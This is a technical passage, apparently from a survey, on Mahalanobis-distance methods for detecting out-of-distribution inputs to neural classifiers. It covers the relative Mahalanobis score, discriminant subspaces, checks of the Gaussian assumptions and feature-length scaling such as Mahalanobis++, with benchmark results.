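| 1 to 9 | 88.1 | not reported |

The 503 low-variance directions alone do as well as all 512. The nine high-variance directions do slightly worse than the Euclidean distance, which reaches 89.3%.

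A second experiment tested how well these directions predict the class. A logistic regression on the first nine components was 94.1% accurate, the same as one on all 512. A regression on components 10 to 512 was 20.5% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes. Kamoi and Kobayashi did not subtract the class means for this test, so the components are those of the total covariance. The comparable detection result is therefore the class-blind one, an AUROC of 93.9% using components 10 to 512.

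On this test, the Mahalanobis score detects unfamiliar inputs almost entirely from information that the classifier does not use. Better measurement of classification confidence therefore explains little of its success, although that was a natural explanation for a score derived from a generative classifier.

The class-blind score also did well in Lee and colleagues' full detector, which perturbs inputs, combines layers and is tuned on OOD examples. Across 18 combinations of network, training set and OOD set, its AUROC was within 0.8 points of the original score's. But all of those AUROCs are above 97%, which leaves little room for a difference.

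### CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10

Ren and colleagues made the same split for a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the near-OOD set. The OOD images had clearly larger terms than the ID images in the 120 directions with the largest variance, but the averages were about the same in the remaining directions. The plain score had an AUROC of 75.0%.

Using only the leading directions improved detection. The AUROC rose as more of them were included, peaked at 79.7% with the first 76, and then fell as the rest added noise. Dropping the leading directions made detection worse, although it had improved detection on SVHN. The best cut-off was found using the OOD images themselves, so an operator could not have known it in advance.

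The class-blind score fails here:

| ID and OOD sets | Plain score | Class-blind score |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 93.9 | 93.9 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 88.5 | 83.8 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 74.9 | 52.9 |

The first row comes from Kamoi and Kobayashi, and the other two come from Ren and colleagues, who used a different network. On the last test, the class-blind score is barely better than chance.

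Later studies have found examples of both patterns. *MaRS* (2026), which applies the Mahalanobis distance to residual vectors from medical images, found that the deviation of OOD images relative to the ID variance was 1.64 times larger in low-variance directions than in high-variance ones. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) scaled feature vectors to length one and projected them onto a residual space. OOD vectors tended to keep more of their length than ID vectors did, both for a ResNet-50 and for a vision transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

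*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) studied unfamiliar artefacts of different colours in images. It suggests that the colour changes shift the features along high-variance directions, where dividing by a large $\lambda_i$ makes the shift contribute little to the score. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) found that the useful directions also differ between networks. It is therefore not safe to adopt a general rule of keeping only the high-variance or only the low-variance directions.

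### The relative Mahalanobis score

Ren and colleagues needed a way to remove the shared directions without choosing a cut-off. They subtract the class-blind distance from the distance to each class:

$$R_c(z) = D_c^2(z) - D_0^2(z)$$

The relative Mahalanobis score is $-\min_c R_c(z)$, which equals $M(z) + D_0^2(z)$. The subtracted distance $D_0^2(z)$ is the same for every class, so the nearest class does not change. Fitting requires one extra mean and one extra covariance matrix, but no OOD examples.

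The score is a likelihood ratio in disguise. If $p_c$ is the Gaussian density of class $c$ and $p_0$ the density of the single Gaussian fitted to all classes, then

$$\max_c \log \frac{p_c(z)}{p_0(z)} = -\tfrac{1}{2} \min_c R_c(z) + \tfrac{1}{2} \log \frac{|\Sigma_0|}{|\Sigma|}$$

The last term is a constant, so both sides rank inputs in the same order. An input scores well if its density is much higher under the model of some class than under the model of the training data as a whole. The idea comes from earlier work with deep generative models, which divided an input's density by its density under a background model.

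A small example shows how the subtraction can help. Suppose one direction separates the classes, and 100 others have the same distribution for every class and for the OOD inputs. An OOD input lies three standard deviations from the nearest class mean in the first direction, which adds 9 to its squared distance. The sum over the 100 shared directions has a standard deviation of about 14, which obscures the extra 9 and leaves the AUROC at about 67%. Using the first direction alone would give an AUROC of about 97%.

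The class-blind distance contains the same 100 terms, because the classes have the same means and variances in those directions. Subtracting it removes these terms exactly. It also removes part of the 9, but only a small part if the classes lie far apart in the first direction, because the total variance there is then large.

Ren and colleagues simulated a larger case with 1,024 features. Two ID classes had means of −1 and 1 in the first feature, OOD points had means of −3 and 3, and the standard deviation was 0.25 in every feature. In the first feature, OOD points are typically eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean, which adds 64 to the squared distance. But the total contribution of the other features has a standard deviation of 45. The plain score had an AUROC of only 83.1%, while the relative score separated ID from OOD points perfectly.

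### Large gains before fine-tuning and small ones after

The simulation was built to favour the relative score, so the tests on real data matter more. The first three used networks trained from scratch. In the genomics test, a network trained on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria must detect sequences from 60 other classes. AUROCs are in percent.

| ID and OOD sets | Plain | Relative | MSP |
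|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 74.9 | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 89.3 |
| Genomics | 53.1 | 69.0 | 66.5 |

The relative score beat the plain score by 1.2 to 15.9 points. Its lead over the MSP was much smaller, below one point on both image tests. On CIFAR-100 and genomics, the plain score was worse than the MSP, so much of the gain from subtracting the background only closed that gap.

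The same subtraction also helped when Ren and colleagues replaced the Gaussians with normalising flows, neural networks that represent more flexible densities. It raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from 76.1% to 78.3%. The flows did better than the plain Gaussians but worse than the Gaussians with the background removed, so the shared directions were a bigger problem here than the shape of the density.

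Ren and colleagues then tested networks pre-trained on large datasets, both before and after fine-tuning (further training on the ID classes). BiT is a large pre-trained ResNet. For the genomics test, they pre-trained BERT, a language model, on DNA sequences. CLINC150 is a dataset of requests to a chatbot.

| Network and test | Plain, before | Relative, before | Plain, after | Relative, after | MSP, after |
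|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 67.2 | 79.9 | 94.4 | 93.1 | 92.3 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 84.9 | 89.7 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 99.5 |
| BiT, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 81.4 | 84.6 | 81.4 | 84.6 | 81.0 |
| BiT, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 86.7 | 89.9 | 94.6 | 94.9 | 85.7 |
| BERT, genomics | 48.5 | 60.4 | 55.9 | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| BERT, CLINC150 | 75.5 | 92.0 | 97.9 | 97.6 | 97.0 |

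Before fine-tuning, the relative score beat the plain score in every comparison, by 3.2 to 16.5 points. It also did better with CLIP, which was not fine-tuned, by 10.4 points with CIFAR-100 as the ID set and 7.6 with CIFAR-10. After fine-tuning, it did worse than the plain score on both ViT tests and on CLINC150, and better by only 0.4 points with BiT on CIFAR-10. The results for BiT on CIFAR-100 are identical to two decimal places before and after fine-tuning, probably because of a copying error, so they are weak evidence about fine-tuning.

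Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes features that do not distinguish the classes, which leaves less for the subtraction to remove. A network pre-trained on millions of varied images has many features irrelevant to ten or a hundred particular classes. This explanation fits the results. Janiak and colleagues also found the largest gains in models that had not been fine-tuned on the ID classes, but neither result rules out other effects of fine-tuning.

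Genomics is the exception, since the relative score kept a 16-point lead there. The plain score was also unstable during training on this task. For the network trained from scratch, the plain score's AUROC fell from 66.2% after 50,000 steps to 53.1% after 500,000, although test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. The relative score improved along with accuracy and then levelled off.

With BERT, the plain score reached 77.5% early in fine-tuning, higher than the relative score's final 72.0%. But test accuracy was still several points below its final value at that stage, and an operator without OOD examples would have no reason to stop training there.

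### What the subtraction removes

Ren and colleagues explain the cancellation for features that all classes share. The derivation below shows exactly which directions remain. It is not in their paper, but it needs only a standard property of covariance matrices.

The offset of a training vector from the overall mean is its offset from its class mean plus the offset of that class mean from the overall mean. Within each class the first part averages zero, so the cross terms vanish when the squares are averaged, and the total covariance splits into two matrices:

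$$\Sigma_0 = \Sigma + B, \qquad B = \sum_c \frac{N_c}{N} (\mu_c - \mu_0)(\mu_c - \mu_0)^\top$$

where $N_c$ is the number of training inputs in class $c$. The matrix $B$ is the between-class scatter. Its rank is at most $C-1$, as *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) also notes, because the offsets of the $C$ class means add up to zero when weighted by class size.

The eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ are only one possible set of directions. *AP-OOD* (2026) points out that other sets of directions give the same squared distance. Here it is better to whiten the features with $\Sigma$ and then use the eigenvectors of the whitened $B$. These are the discriminant directions of linear discriminant analysis. Let $u_j$ be the coordinate of $z$ along the $j$-th of them, measured from the overall mean, and $m_{cj}$ the coordinate of the mean of class $c$. The eigenvalue $\beta_j$ is the ratio of the variance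 between classes to the variance within them. If $B$ has rank $r$, then

$$D_c^2(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{r} (u_j - m_{cj})^2 + \sum_{j=r+1}^{d} u_j^2$$

$$D_0^2(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \frac{u_j^2}{1+\beta_j} + \sum_{j=r+1}^{d} u_j^2$$

The second sum is the same in both lines, since all class means coincide with the overall mean in those directions. It cancels in the subtraction:

$$R_c(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \left[ (u_j - m_{cj})^2 - \frac{u_j^2}{1+\beta_j} \right]$$

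The relative score therefore depends on $z$ through at most $C-1$ numbers. For a network with 512 features and ten classes, the score is unaffected by at least 503 directions, however far an input deviates in them.

The plain squared distance is the sum of the class-blind distance and $R_c(z)$, and the two studies above each examined a different part of that sum. For the CIFAR-10 network of Kamoi and Kobayashi, at least 503 of the 512 terms are identical in the plain and class-blind distances, so it is unsurprising that the two distances detected SVHN equally well. With 100 classes, up to 99 terms can differ, and the class-blind distance shrinks the terms for directions in which the classes lie far apart. If the near-OOD signal is in those directions, the class-blind distance will lose most of it.

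The cancellation is exact for matrices estimated from the same training data, even if the estimates are poor. It also holds with a ridge term, provided both matrices use the same $\varepsilon$. It fails if the matrices are shrunk by different amounts, because the shared directions then have different weights in the two distances and part of the noise no longer cancels.

### The four points again

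In the earlier example with two classes at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), the between-class scatter adds 4 to the variance of the first feature. The shared covariance is diag(1, 0.25), so the total covariance is diag(5, 0.25). In this model, a cut-off at about −2.6 on the relative score accepts 95% of ID inputs.

| Feature vector | Squared distance to nearest mean | Class-blind squared distance | Relative score | Plain decision | Relative decision |
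|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | accept | accept |
| (2, 3) | 36 | 36.8 | 0.8 | reject | accept |
| (10, 0) | 64 | 20 | −44 | reject | reject |
| (0, 0) | 4 | 0 | −4 | accept | reject |

Neither the relative score nor the GDA posterior distinguishes (2, 3) from the class centre, because the point differs from the centre only in the second feature, where the two classes have the same mean.

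But the relative score uses the discriminant directions differently from a softmax. It rejects (10, 0), which has the highest posterior of the four points, because that point is far beyond both classes. It also rejects (0, 0), which the plain score accepts. Here it agrees with softmax confidence, which is lowest halfway between the classes.

Completing the square in the formula for $R_c(z)$ gives the general pattern:

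$$R_c(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \left[ w_j \left( u_j - \frac{m_{cj}}{w_j} \right)^2 - \frac{m_{cj}^2}{\beta_j} \right], \qquad w_j = \frac{\beta_j}{1+\beta_j}$$

Each discriminant direction has a weight $w_j$ between 0 and 1. The weight is 0.9 if the variance between classes is nine times the variance within them, and 0.09 if it is a tenth of the variance within them. The subtraction reduces the contribution of weak discriminant directions and removes shared ones. It also moves the best possible score from the class mean to a point somewhat further out, which is (2.5, 0) in the example.

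The number of directions the relative score ignores depends on the number of classes and the number of features. With a thousand classes and the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, it ignores at least 1,049 directions. A ViT with 768 features has fewer features than classes, so there may be no direction in which all the class means coincide, and the relative score then only reduces the weight of some directions.

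### The far-OOD test

The derivation suggests that the relative score should do worse than the plain score on far-OOD images if the directions outside the discriminant subspace carry most of the far-OOD signal, as they did for SVHN. Zhang and colleagues measured both scores on the last layer, with a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a ResNet-18 for the other training sets. AUROCs are in percent.

| Training set | Near-OOD, plain | Near-OOD, relative | Far-OOD, plain | Far-OOD, relative |
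|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.2 | 89.8 | 89.7 | 92.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.7 | 80.2 | 69.4 | 82.9 |
| ImageNet-200 | 61.9 | 82.6 | 74.7 | 88.1 |
| ImageNet | 55.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 86.4 |

Contrary to the prediction, the relative score had the higher far-OOD average in all four cases, by 2.5 to 13.5 points. With CIFAR-10, it uses at most nine of the 512 directions and still does better than the distance that uses all of them.

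One likely reason is that far-OOD images also look unusual in the discriminant directions. If their features lie between the class means, as at (0, 0), the relative score rejects them without using the other directions. Removing those directions then discards little signal and a lot of noise. For every training set, the gain was smaller on far-OOD than on near-OOD images. This could mean that some useful signal was lost, but the plain score also had less room to improve on far-OOD images because it was already better on them.

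An average over several collections can also hide a worse result on one of them. A detector that uses only the relative score still misses inputs like (2, 3) because of the blind directions. The benchmark shows that such inputs were too rare in these collections to determine the average.

### Scoring both subspaces

A detector can use both kinds of evidence and weight them separately. Kamoi and Kobayashi tried an early version of this by combining the class-blind score with ODIN, which uses the logits. They fitted the combination on SVHN and tested it on other OOD datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, the AUROC rose from 92.9% to 98.8% for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, but fell from 85.1% to 70.0% for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. In the second case, weights learned on one kind of OOD input again failed on another.

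*Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) adds a different signal to an existing detector to improve near-OOD detection. It gives each class its own 16-dimensional subspace and measures the Mahalanobis distance within the predicted class's subspace. With so few dimensions, a separate covariance for each class is practical even on ImageNet. The signal doesn't capture anything outside that subspace, so it is meant to supplement the existing detector.

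Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *WDiscOOD*, split the feature space along the lines of the derivation above. Their method has four steps:

1. Whiten the features with the shared covariance.
2. Project them onto the leading discriminant directions and measure the distance $g$ to the nearest class mean.
3. Project them onto the remaining directions and measure the distance $h$ to the mean of all the training data.
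4. Use $-(g + \alpha h)$ as the score, where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the remaining directions.

If the first subspace contains all the differences between class means, $g^2 + h^2$ is the plain squared Mahalanobis distance, so the new detector uses the same information as the plain score but balances the two parts differently. Chen and colleagues used 1,000 discriminant directions and $\alpha = 5$ for a ResNet-50, and 500 directions and $\alpha = 1$ for a ViT. The table gives averages over six OOD sets for ImageNet, in percent.

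| Score | ResNet-50, AUROC | ResNet-50, FPR95 | ViT, AUROC | ViT, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 74.8 | 73.9 | 88.9 | 43.5 |
| Plain Mahalanobis | 86.6 | 53.2 | 94.3 | 27.2 |
| Remaining directions only | 86.6 | 53.7 | 93.7 | 30.4 |
| Both subspaces | 87.2 | 49.9 | 94.4 | 26.4 |

On the ResNet-50, the remaining directions alone match the plain score, which repeats Kamoi and Kobayashi's result with a thousand classes. Combining the subspaces improves AUROC by 0.6 points on the ResNet-50 and 0.2 on the ViT. It also lowers FPR95 on the ResNet-50 by 3.3 points, which is a more useful improvement.

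The discriminant directions were better at detecting images from two collections of scenes and from iNaturalist, which contains photographs of plants and animals. The remaining directions were better at detecting textures and images from two collections of varied objects. This split does not match the usual near/far division, so knowing whether to expect near-OOD or far-OOD inputs would not be enough to choose $\alpha$.

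The ResNet-50 results also conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues. On the three OOD collections that both studies use (iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O), the plain Mahalanobis score averages 92.8% in the tests of Chen and colleagues and 74.3% in the benchmark. The energy score averages 50.6% and 89.5%, respectively. Such large differences in opposite directions suggest that the two networks were trained differently, although they share an architecture. Giving the remaining directions five times the weight helps on one network, while removing them on the other raises the far-OOD average by 12 points.

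## Checking the Gaussian assumptions and repairing the features

The Mahalanobis score assumes that the features of each class are Gaussian and that all classes have the same covariance matrix. An operator can test both assumptions with ID data alone. Müller and Hein developed such tests to explain why the score works well on some networks and badly on others. Their main example is SwinV2-B, a vision transformer pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. It classifies 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly, but its Mahalanobis score has an FPR95 of 58.2% on NINCO, a set of photographs cleaned to remove ImageNet classes. A ViT trained with augreg, which combines augmentation and regularisation, is less accurate, at 84.5%, but its FPR95 is 31.3%.

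### Lengths of the feature vectors

Gaussian vectors with many entries have nearly constant length. If a class has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the squared length $\|z\|^2$ of its feature vectors has the average and variance

$$\mathbb{E}\|z\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma) + \|\mu\|^2, \qquad \operatorname{Var}\|z\|^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \left(2\lambda_i^2 + 4\mu_i^2\lambda_i\right)$$

where $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances, and $\mu_i$ is the coordinate of the mean along the eigenvector with variance $\lambda_i$. With 1,024 features, a variance of 1 in every direction and $\|\mu\|^2 = 1{,}024$, the squared length averages 2,048 with a standard deviation of 78. The length itself then varies by only about 2%.

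Lengths vary more if a few directions hold most of the variance, so no fixed percentage suits every network. The check instead compares the lengths of each class's real training vectors with those of random vectors drawn from its fitted Gaussian. The features fail if the real lengths vary much more than the random ones, either within classes or between them.

The comparison also tests the assumption of a shared covariance. In class $c$, the squared lengths of the real features average $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_c) + \|\mu_c\|^2$ and those of the simulated features average $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma) + \|\mu_c\|^2$, so the averages differ by $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_c) - \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$, the total variance of the class minus that of the shared matrix.

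For SwinV2-B, the simulated lengths barely varied, while the real ones had heavy tails and differed strongly between classes. Müller and Hein also plotted the lengths for four ViTs with the same architecture but different training, and only the augreg network's lengths varied little.

### Quantile plots of centred features

A quantile plot checks whether the features are Gaussian along one direction at a time. We subtract each training vector's class mean, take the component along the chosen direction and divide by the standard deviation of these components. We then plot the sorted values against the quantiles of a standard normal distribution. If the features are Gaussian along that direction, the points lie on the diagonal. Heavy tails put the points below the diagonal at the left end and above it at the right end.

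Müller and Hein found very heavy tails in all three directions they plotted for SwinV2-B and for DeiT3, another vision transformer. The points for the augreg network stayed close to the diagonal.

They take the heavy tails as evidence that the classes are not Gaussian. But the plot pools all the classes, and Gaussian classes with unequal variances also produce heavy tails when pooled. With two equally common classes that have the same mean and standard deviations of 1 and 2, values more than four pooled standard deviations from the mean are about 12 times as common as in a single Gaussian. Dividing each class by its own standard deviation before pooling would distinguish between the two explanations.

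### Deviation of class variances from the shared one

After whitening, the shared variance is 1 in every direction, so it is easy to measure how far each class departs from it. Let

$$A_c = \Sigma^{-1/2}(\Sigma_c - \Sigma)\Sigma^{-1/2}$$

For a direction $u$ of length one, $u^\top A_c u$ is the relative deviation of the class variance from the shared variance. Müller and Hein average its square over all directions,

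$$\mathbb{E}_u\left[(u^\top A_c u)^2\right] = \frac{2\operatorname{tr}(A_c^2) + \operatorname{tr}(A_c)^2}{d(d+2)}$$

and then over all classes. The result is 0.26 for SwinV2-B, 0.24 for DeiT3 and 0.05 for the augreg ViT. Taking square roots, class variances typically differ from the shared one by about 51%, 49% and 22%.

Sampling error alone gives a value of about $2/n$ for Gaussian classes with $n$ images each. For ImageNet that is 0.0015, and even the augreg network's value is higher, so its classes do differ in their variances. With 50 images per class, sampling error would give 0.04, and a result of 0.05 would be weak evidence that the variances differ.

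A network with a large deviation can still detect OOD inputs well. ConvNeXtV2-B, a convolutional network, has a deviation of 0.23, but its Mahalanobis score has an average FPR95 of 25.0% over five OOD sets, slightly better than the augreg network's 25.7%. Across the 11 networks for which Müller and Hein report the deviation, its correlation with FPR95 is only about 0.1. The deviation is therefore more useful for finding a violated assumption than for choosing between networks.

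### Score against feature length

Another check is to plot each held-out input's score against the length of its feature vector. A good detector should show little relation between them. For SwinV2-B, Müller and Hein found that short vectors got high scores and long ones low scores, whether the image was ID or OOD. They found the same pattern for a ConvNeXt and a CLIP network, but not for the augreg ViT.

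To test the effect directly, they multiplied the SwinV2-B feature vectors of the NINCO images by a factor $\alpha$ and left the ID vectors unchanged. The detector rejected every OOD image at $\alpha = 2$. It accepted all of them at $\alpha \approx 0.5$ and also at $\alpha = 0$, where every OOD vector is zero.

Multiplying out the squared distance shows how this can happen:

$$D_c^2(\alpha z) = \alpha^2 z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z - 2\alpha\, z^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

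At $\alpha = 0$, only the last term remains, which is the squared distance from the origin to the class mean. With 1,024 features, an ID input's squared distance to its own class mean averages about 1,024. If the squared distance from the origin to any class mean is less than that, the detector treats the origin as a typical input.

Suppose the last term is 500, $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$ is 2,000 and the middle term is zero. The squared distance is then 2,500 at $\alpha = 1$, 1,000 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 500 at $\alpha = 0$. A detector with a cut-off of 1,100 rejects the original vector but accepts both shorter ones. As described earlier, a one-sided threshold has this weakness because it accepts inputs even when they are much closer to a class mean than real ID inputs are.

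It also explains why the Mahalanobis score can miss some very simple images. A black or single-colour image has little variation, so it often produces small activations and a short feature vector. Vector length is less predictable for natural OOD images. Many NINCO images have short vectors in SwinV2-B, but Müller and Hein found that NINCO vectors are often longer than ImageNet ones in other networks, so rejecting short vectors is not a general solution.

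### False alarms by class

The last check is to count the rejected ID inputs in each class. If the detector rejects 5% of the images at random, a class with 50 test images will have 2.5 rejected on average, and only about one such class in 6,000 will have ten or more rejected. Several classes with that many rejections mean that the shared covariance is too narrow for them, or that the network represents some of their images badly. If too many classes have no rejections, the threshold may be too loose for them.

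### Why separate covariances do not solve the problem

Giving each class its own covariance matrix would address unequal class variances most directly, but ImageNet, as shown earlier, has too few training images per class to estimate these matrices accurately. The Gaussian mixture that Müller and Hein used as a baseline had a lower FPR95 than the plain Mahalanobis score on only three of 44 networks, and it did not beat Mahalanobis++ on any of them.

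For the reasons given earlier, this is weak evidence against separate covariances, but it gives little reason to prefer a mixture when a much simpler change to the features works better.

### Scaling the features to length one

Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length:

$$\hat z = \frac{z}{\|z\|}$$

It then computes the class means and shared covariance from the scaled training vectors, and scales each new input's features the same way before scoring it. The rest of the procedure stays the same, and no part of it needs OOD data.

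Kamoi and Kobayashi described a problem in which each class stretches outwards from the origin in its own direction. Scaling removes that stretch and leaves only the differences in angle. In SwinV2-B, the variance deviation fell from 0.26 to 0.12 and the quantile plots moved closer to the diagonal. The rejected ID images came from 728 classes instead of 634, which closes about a third of the gap to the roughly 920 classes that random rejection would affect. Scaling lowered the variance deviation in 10 of the 11 networks and left it at 0.05 in the augreg ViT.

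Any ridge term needs a new value after the feature vectors are scaled to unit length, because the variances along all directions now add up to less than 1. With 1,024 features, the average eigenvalue of the covariance is below 0.001. A ridge of 0.1 would be more than 100 times that average and would make the score nearly equivalent to Euclidean distance.

Scaling also discards information. In the four-point example, the class centre (2, 0) and the distant point (10, 0) both become (1, 0), so the detector gives them the same score. Scaling also removes the guarantee that the score falls below any threshold when an input to a ReLU network grows without limit. The features of such an input approach a fixed direction, so the score levels off. A feature vector of all zeros has no direction, so an implementation has to handle it separately.

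### Results before and after scaling

Müller and Hein compared the two scores on 44 ImageNet networks. The table gives the FPR95 in percent, averaged over five OOD sets.

| Network | Plain score | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 95.5 | 44.5 |
| SwinV2-B | 41.6 | 26.7 |
| ViT-B16, augreg2 | 54.2 | 38.2 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 27.8 | 18.8 |
| DeiT3-B16 | 39.8 | 32.5 |
| ViT-B16, augreg | 25.7 | 28.3 |
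| ViT-L16, augreg | 21.0 | 23.9 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 49.5 | 52.0 |
| Average of all 44 | 42.5 | 34.9 |

Contrastive training pulls images of the same class together in feature space and pushes other images apart. For that ResNet-50, the plain score was almost useless, and scaling more than halved the score's FPR95.

Scaling lowered the FPR95 in 41 of the 44 networks. In the three exceptions, all in the table, it rose by less than three points. For the relative score, scaling lowered the average from 41.8% to 38.9%.

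On NINCO alone, Mahalanobis++ lowered the average FPR95 from 53.8% to 42.9%. This comparison is more reliable because most of the other OOD sets contain some images of ImageNet classes. Müller and Hein also ran 17 tests with noise and other simple synthetic images, and counted a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of its images. The plain score failed 10 tests with SwinV2-B, 14 with a CLIP network and 5 with ConvNeXtV2. After scaling, all three networks passed every test.

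On CIFAR-100, scaling improved all eight networks tested and lowered the average FPR95 from 52.5% to 44.1%. Müller and Hein describe these differences as smaller than those on ImageNet, but the average gain is slightly larger (8.4 points versus 7.6).

As the checks predicted, scaling does not help the augreg networks, because their feature lengths already varied little. The augreg2 network started from the same pre-trained weights as its augreg counterpart and differed only in fine-tuning. It is slightly more accurate, but its feature lengths vary widely and its FPR95 with the plain score is more than twice as high. Scaling removes more than half of the FPR95 gap, so feature length explains much of the problem but not all.

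The ordinary ResNet-50 fails for another reason. Scaling lowered its FPR95 on near-OOD images from 75.5% to 65.4%, but raised it on far-OOD images from 32.2% to 43.0%. A ResNet-101 shows the same pattern. In these networks, the length seems to help detect images that look very different from the training data, and scaling removes that information.

Mahalanobis++ may work because scaling makes the shared covariance fit better, but this explanation is less certain than the method's benefit. Across the 11 networks with a reported variance deviation, a larger fall in the deviation tended to accompany a larger fall in FPR95 (correlation about 0.5), which supports the explanation.

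But a better-fitting covariance matrix can account for little of the gain from Mahalanobis++ in three ImageNet networks evaluated in *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026). Averaged over these networks, the plain Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 80.2% and Mahalanobis++ had 87.8%. Euclidean distance, which uses no covariance matrix, still had 87.4%, apparently on the same scaled features.

### Removing only part of the length

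Scaling to length one is an all-or-nothing choice. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *Dissecting Mahalanobis*, replace it with a range of choices by dividing each vector by a power of its length:

$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\|z\|^\beta}$$

The new length is $\|z\|^{1-\beta}$. Vectors of length 10 and 40 keep their lengths at $\beta = 0$, have lengths of about 3.2 and 6.3 at $\beta = 0.5$, and both have length 1 at $\beta = 1$. When $\beta$ is above 1, the order reverses. At $\beta = 2$, for example, the lengths are 0.1 and 0.025. A negative $\beta$ exaggerates the original differences in length.

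Their procedure whitens the features first, then applies the same scaling to the features and the class means. Mahalanobis++ scales the features before estimating the covariance, so $\beta = 1$ is similar to it but not identical. With $\beta = 1$, the FPR95 rose for the two augreg ViTs that Mahalanobis++ also made worse, from 35.7% to 38.7% for the base-size model and from 25.3% to 28.2% for the large one. It also rose slightly, from 37.0% to 37.8%, for EVA02-L, a vision transformer that Mahalanobis++ improved in Müller and Hein's tests.

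The best $\beta$ varied widely between networks and OOD sets, over a search range of −2 to 3. To choose it without the target OOD images, Janiak and colleagues trained a regression model that predicts $\beta$ from measurements of the ID features, such as the eigenvalues of their covariance. Averaged over 15 networks, the results were:

| Choice of $\beta$ | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| 0, the plain score | 41.5 |
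| 1, length one | 39.2 |
| Predicted by the regression | 37.5 |
| Best for each OOD set, chosen in hindsight | 35.8 |

Janiak and colleagues describe the prediction as using only ID data, but the regression must first be fitted to the best $\beta$ for each network on other OOD sets. The test held out one OOD set at a time but no networks, so the regression had been fitted to good values of $\beta$ for the same network it was tested on. The results therefore show that a $\beta$ tuned on some OOD sets often suits another, but not that ID measurements can be used to choose $\beta$ for a new network. The regression explained only 25% of the variation in the best $\beta$. Without any OOD examples, $\beta = 1$ is the simpler choice unless the checks show that lengths vary little.

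### Predicting performance from the shape of the features

Janiak and colleagues also looked for ID measurements that predict how well the score will work. Classification accuracy was a poor predictor, since accuracy gaps of more than 10 points often made no difference to detection.

The best predictor combined two measurements. One is the local intrinsic dimension, the quantity behind the LID detector of adversarial images described earlier. With $r_j$ the distance from a point to its $j$-th nearest neighbour, it is

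$$\text{LID}_k = -\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right]^{-1}$$

The other is the slope of a line fitted to the logarithms of the shared covariance's eigenvalues, sorted from largest to smallest. A steep negative slope means the variance within classes is concentrated in a few directions. The product of the two had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the FPR95 of the Mahalanobis score, and detection was better when the product was closer to zero.

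Janiak and colleagues explain this as a balance in which features with a low local dimension need a steep slope, while those with a high local dimension can have a shallow one. The product does not quite capture this balance, because it is closest to zero when the dimension is low and the slope is shallow. They also chose the product after comparing many measurements on the same networks, so it should be tested on new networks before anyone uses it to choose between networks.

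Their analysis of individual directions gives another reason for caution. For each eigenvector of the shared covariance, they measured how much larger the average term $y_i^2/\lambda_i$ was for OOD inputs than for ID inputs. They also computed the FPR95 with a growing number of directions, starting from either the largest or the smallest eigenvalue. Some networks did best with a few directions, while others needed nearly all of them. A ViT pre-trained on the larger ImageNet did best with only the lower-variance half of the directions.

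A large average difference between OOD and ID inputs did not guarantee good detection. One version of BEiTv2, a vision transformer, had a larger average difference than another version but detected OOD inputs no better. The average can be large even when most OOD inputs are hard to detect, and those inputs matter most for FPR95. For example, if a term is 101 for 10% of OOD inputs and 1 for the other 90%, its average is 11, but that direction does not help detect the 90%.

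### Adding the spread of distances across classes

The Mahalanobis score uses only the nearest class mean and ignores the distances to all the others. Kim and Yoon found that an ID input is usually close to one mean and far from the rest, while an OOD input's distances are more even. Their detector, MahaVar, adds the variance of the squared distances across classes to Mahalanobis++:

$$S(z) = -\min_c D_c^2(\hat z) + \alpha \operatorname{Var}_c\left[D_c^2(\hat z)\right]$$

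In an idealised network, every ID feature vector lies exactly on its class mean, and all the means are the same distance $K$ apart. Of the squared distances from an ID feature vector to the $C$ class means, one is then 0 and the other $C-1$ are $K^2$, so their variance is $(C-1)K^4/C^2$. For an input equally far from every mean, the variance is zero.

The variance term is closely related to the logits of the GDA classifier. With equal priors, $D_c^2(z) = z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z - 2a_c$, and the first part is the same for every class, so

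$$\operatorname{Var}_c\left[D_c^2(z)\right] = 4\operatorname{Var}_c\left[a_c\right]$$

MahaVar therefore adds a measure of the logits' spread to a distance that the logits do not contain. Without scaling, this can give inputs higher scores for being far away. In the four-point example with $\alpha = 0.05$, the distant point (10, 0) would score 16 and the class centre (2, 0) only 3.2. Scaling to length one prevents this by limiting the size of the logits.

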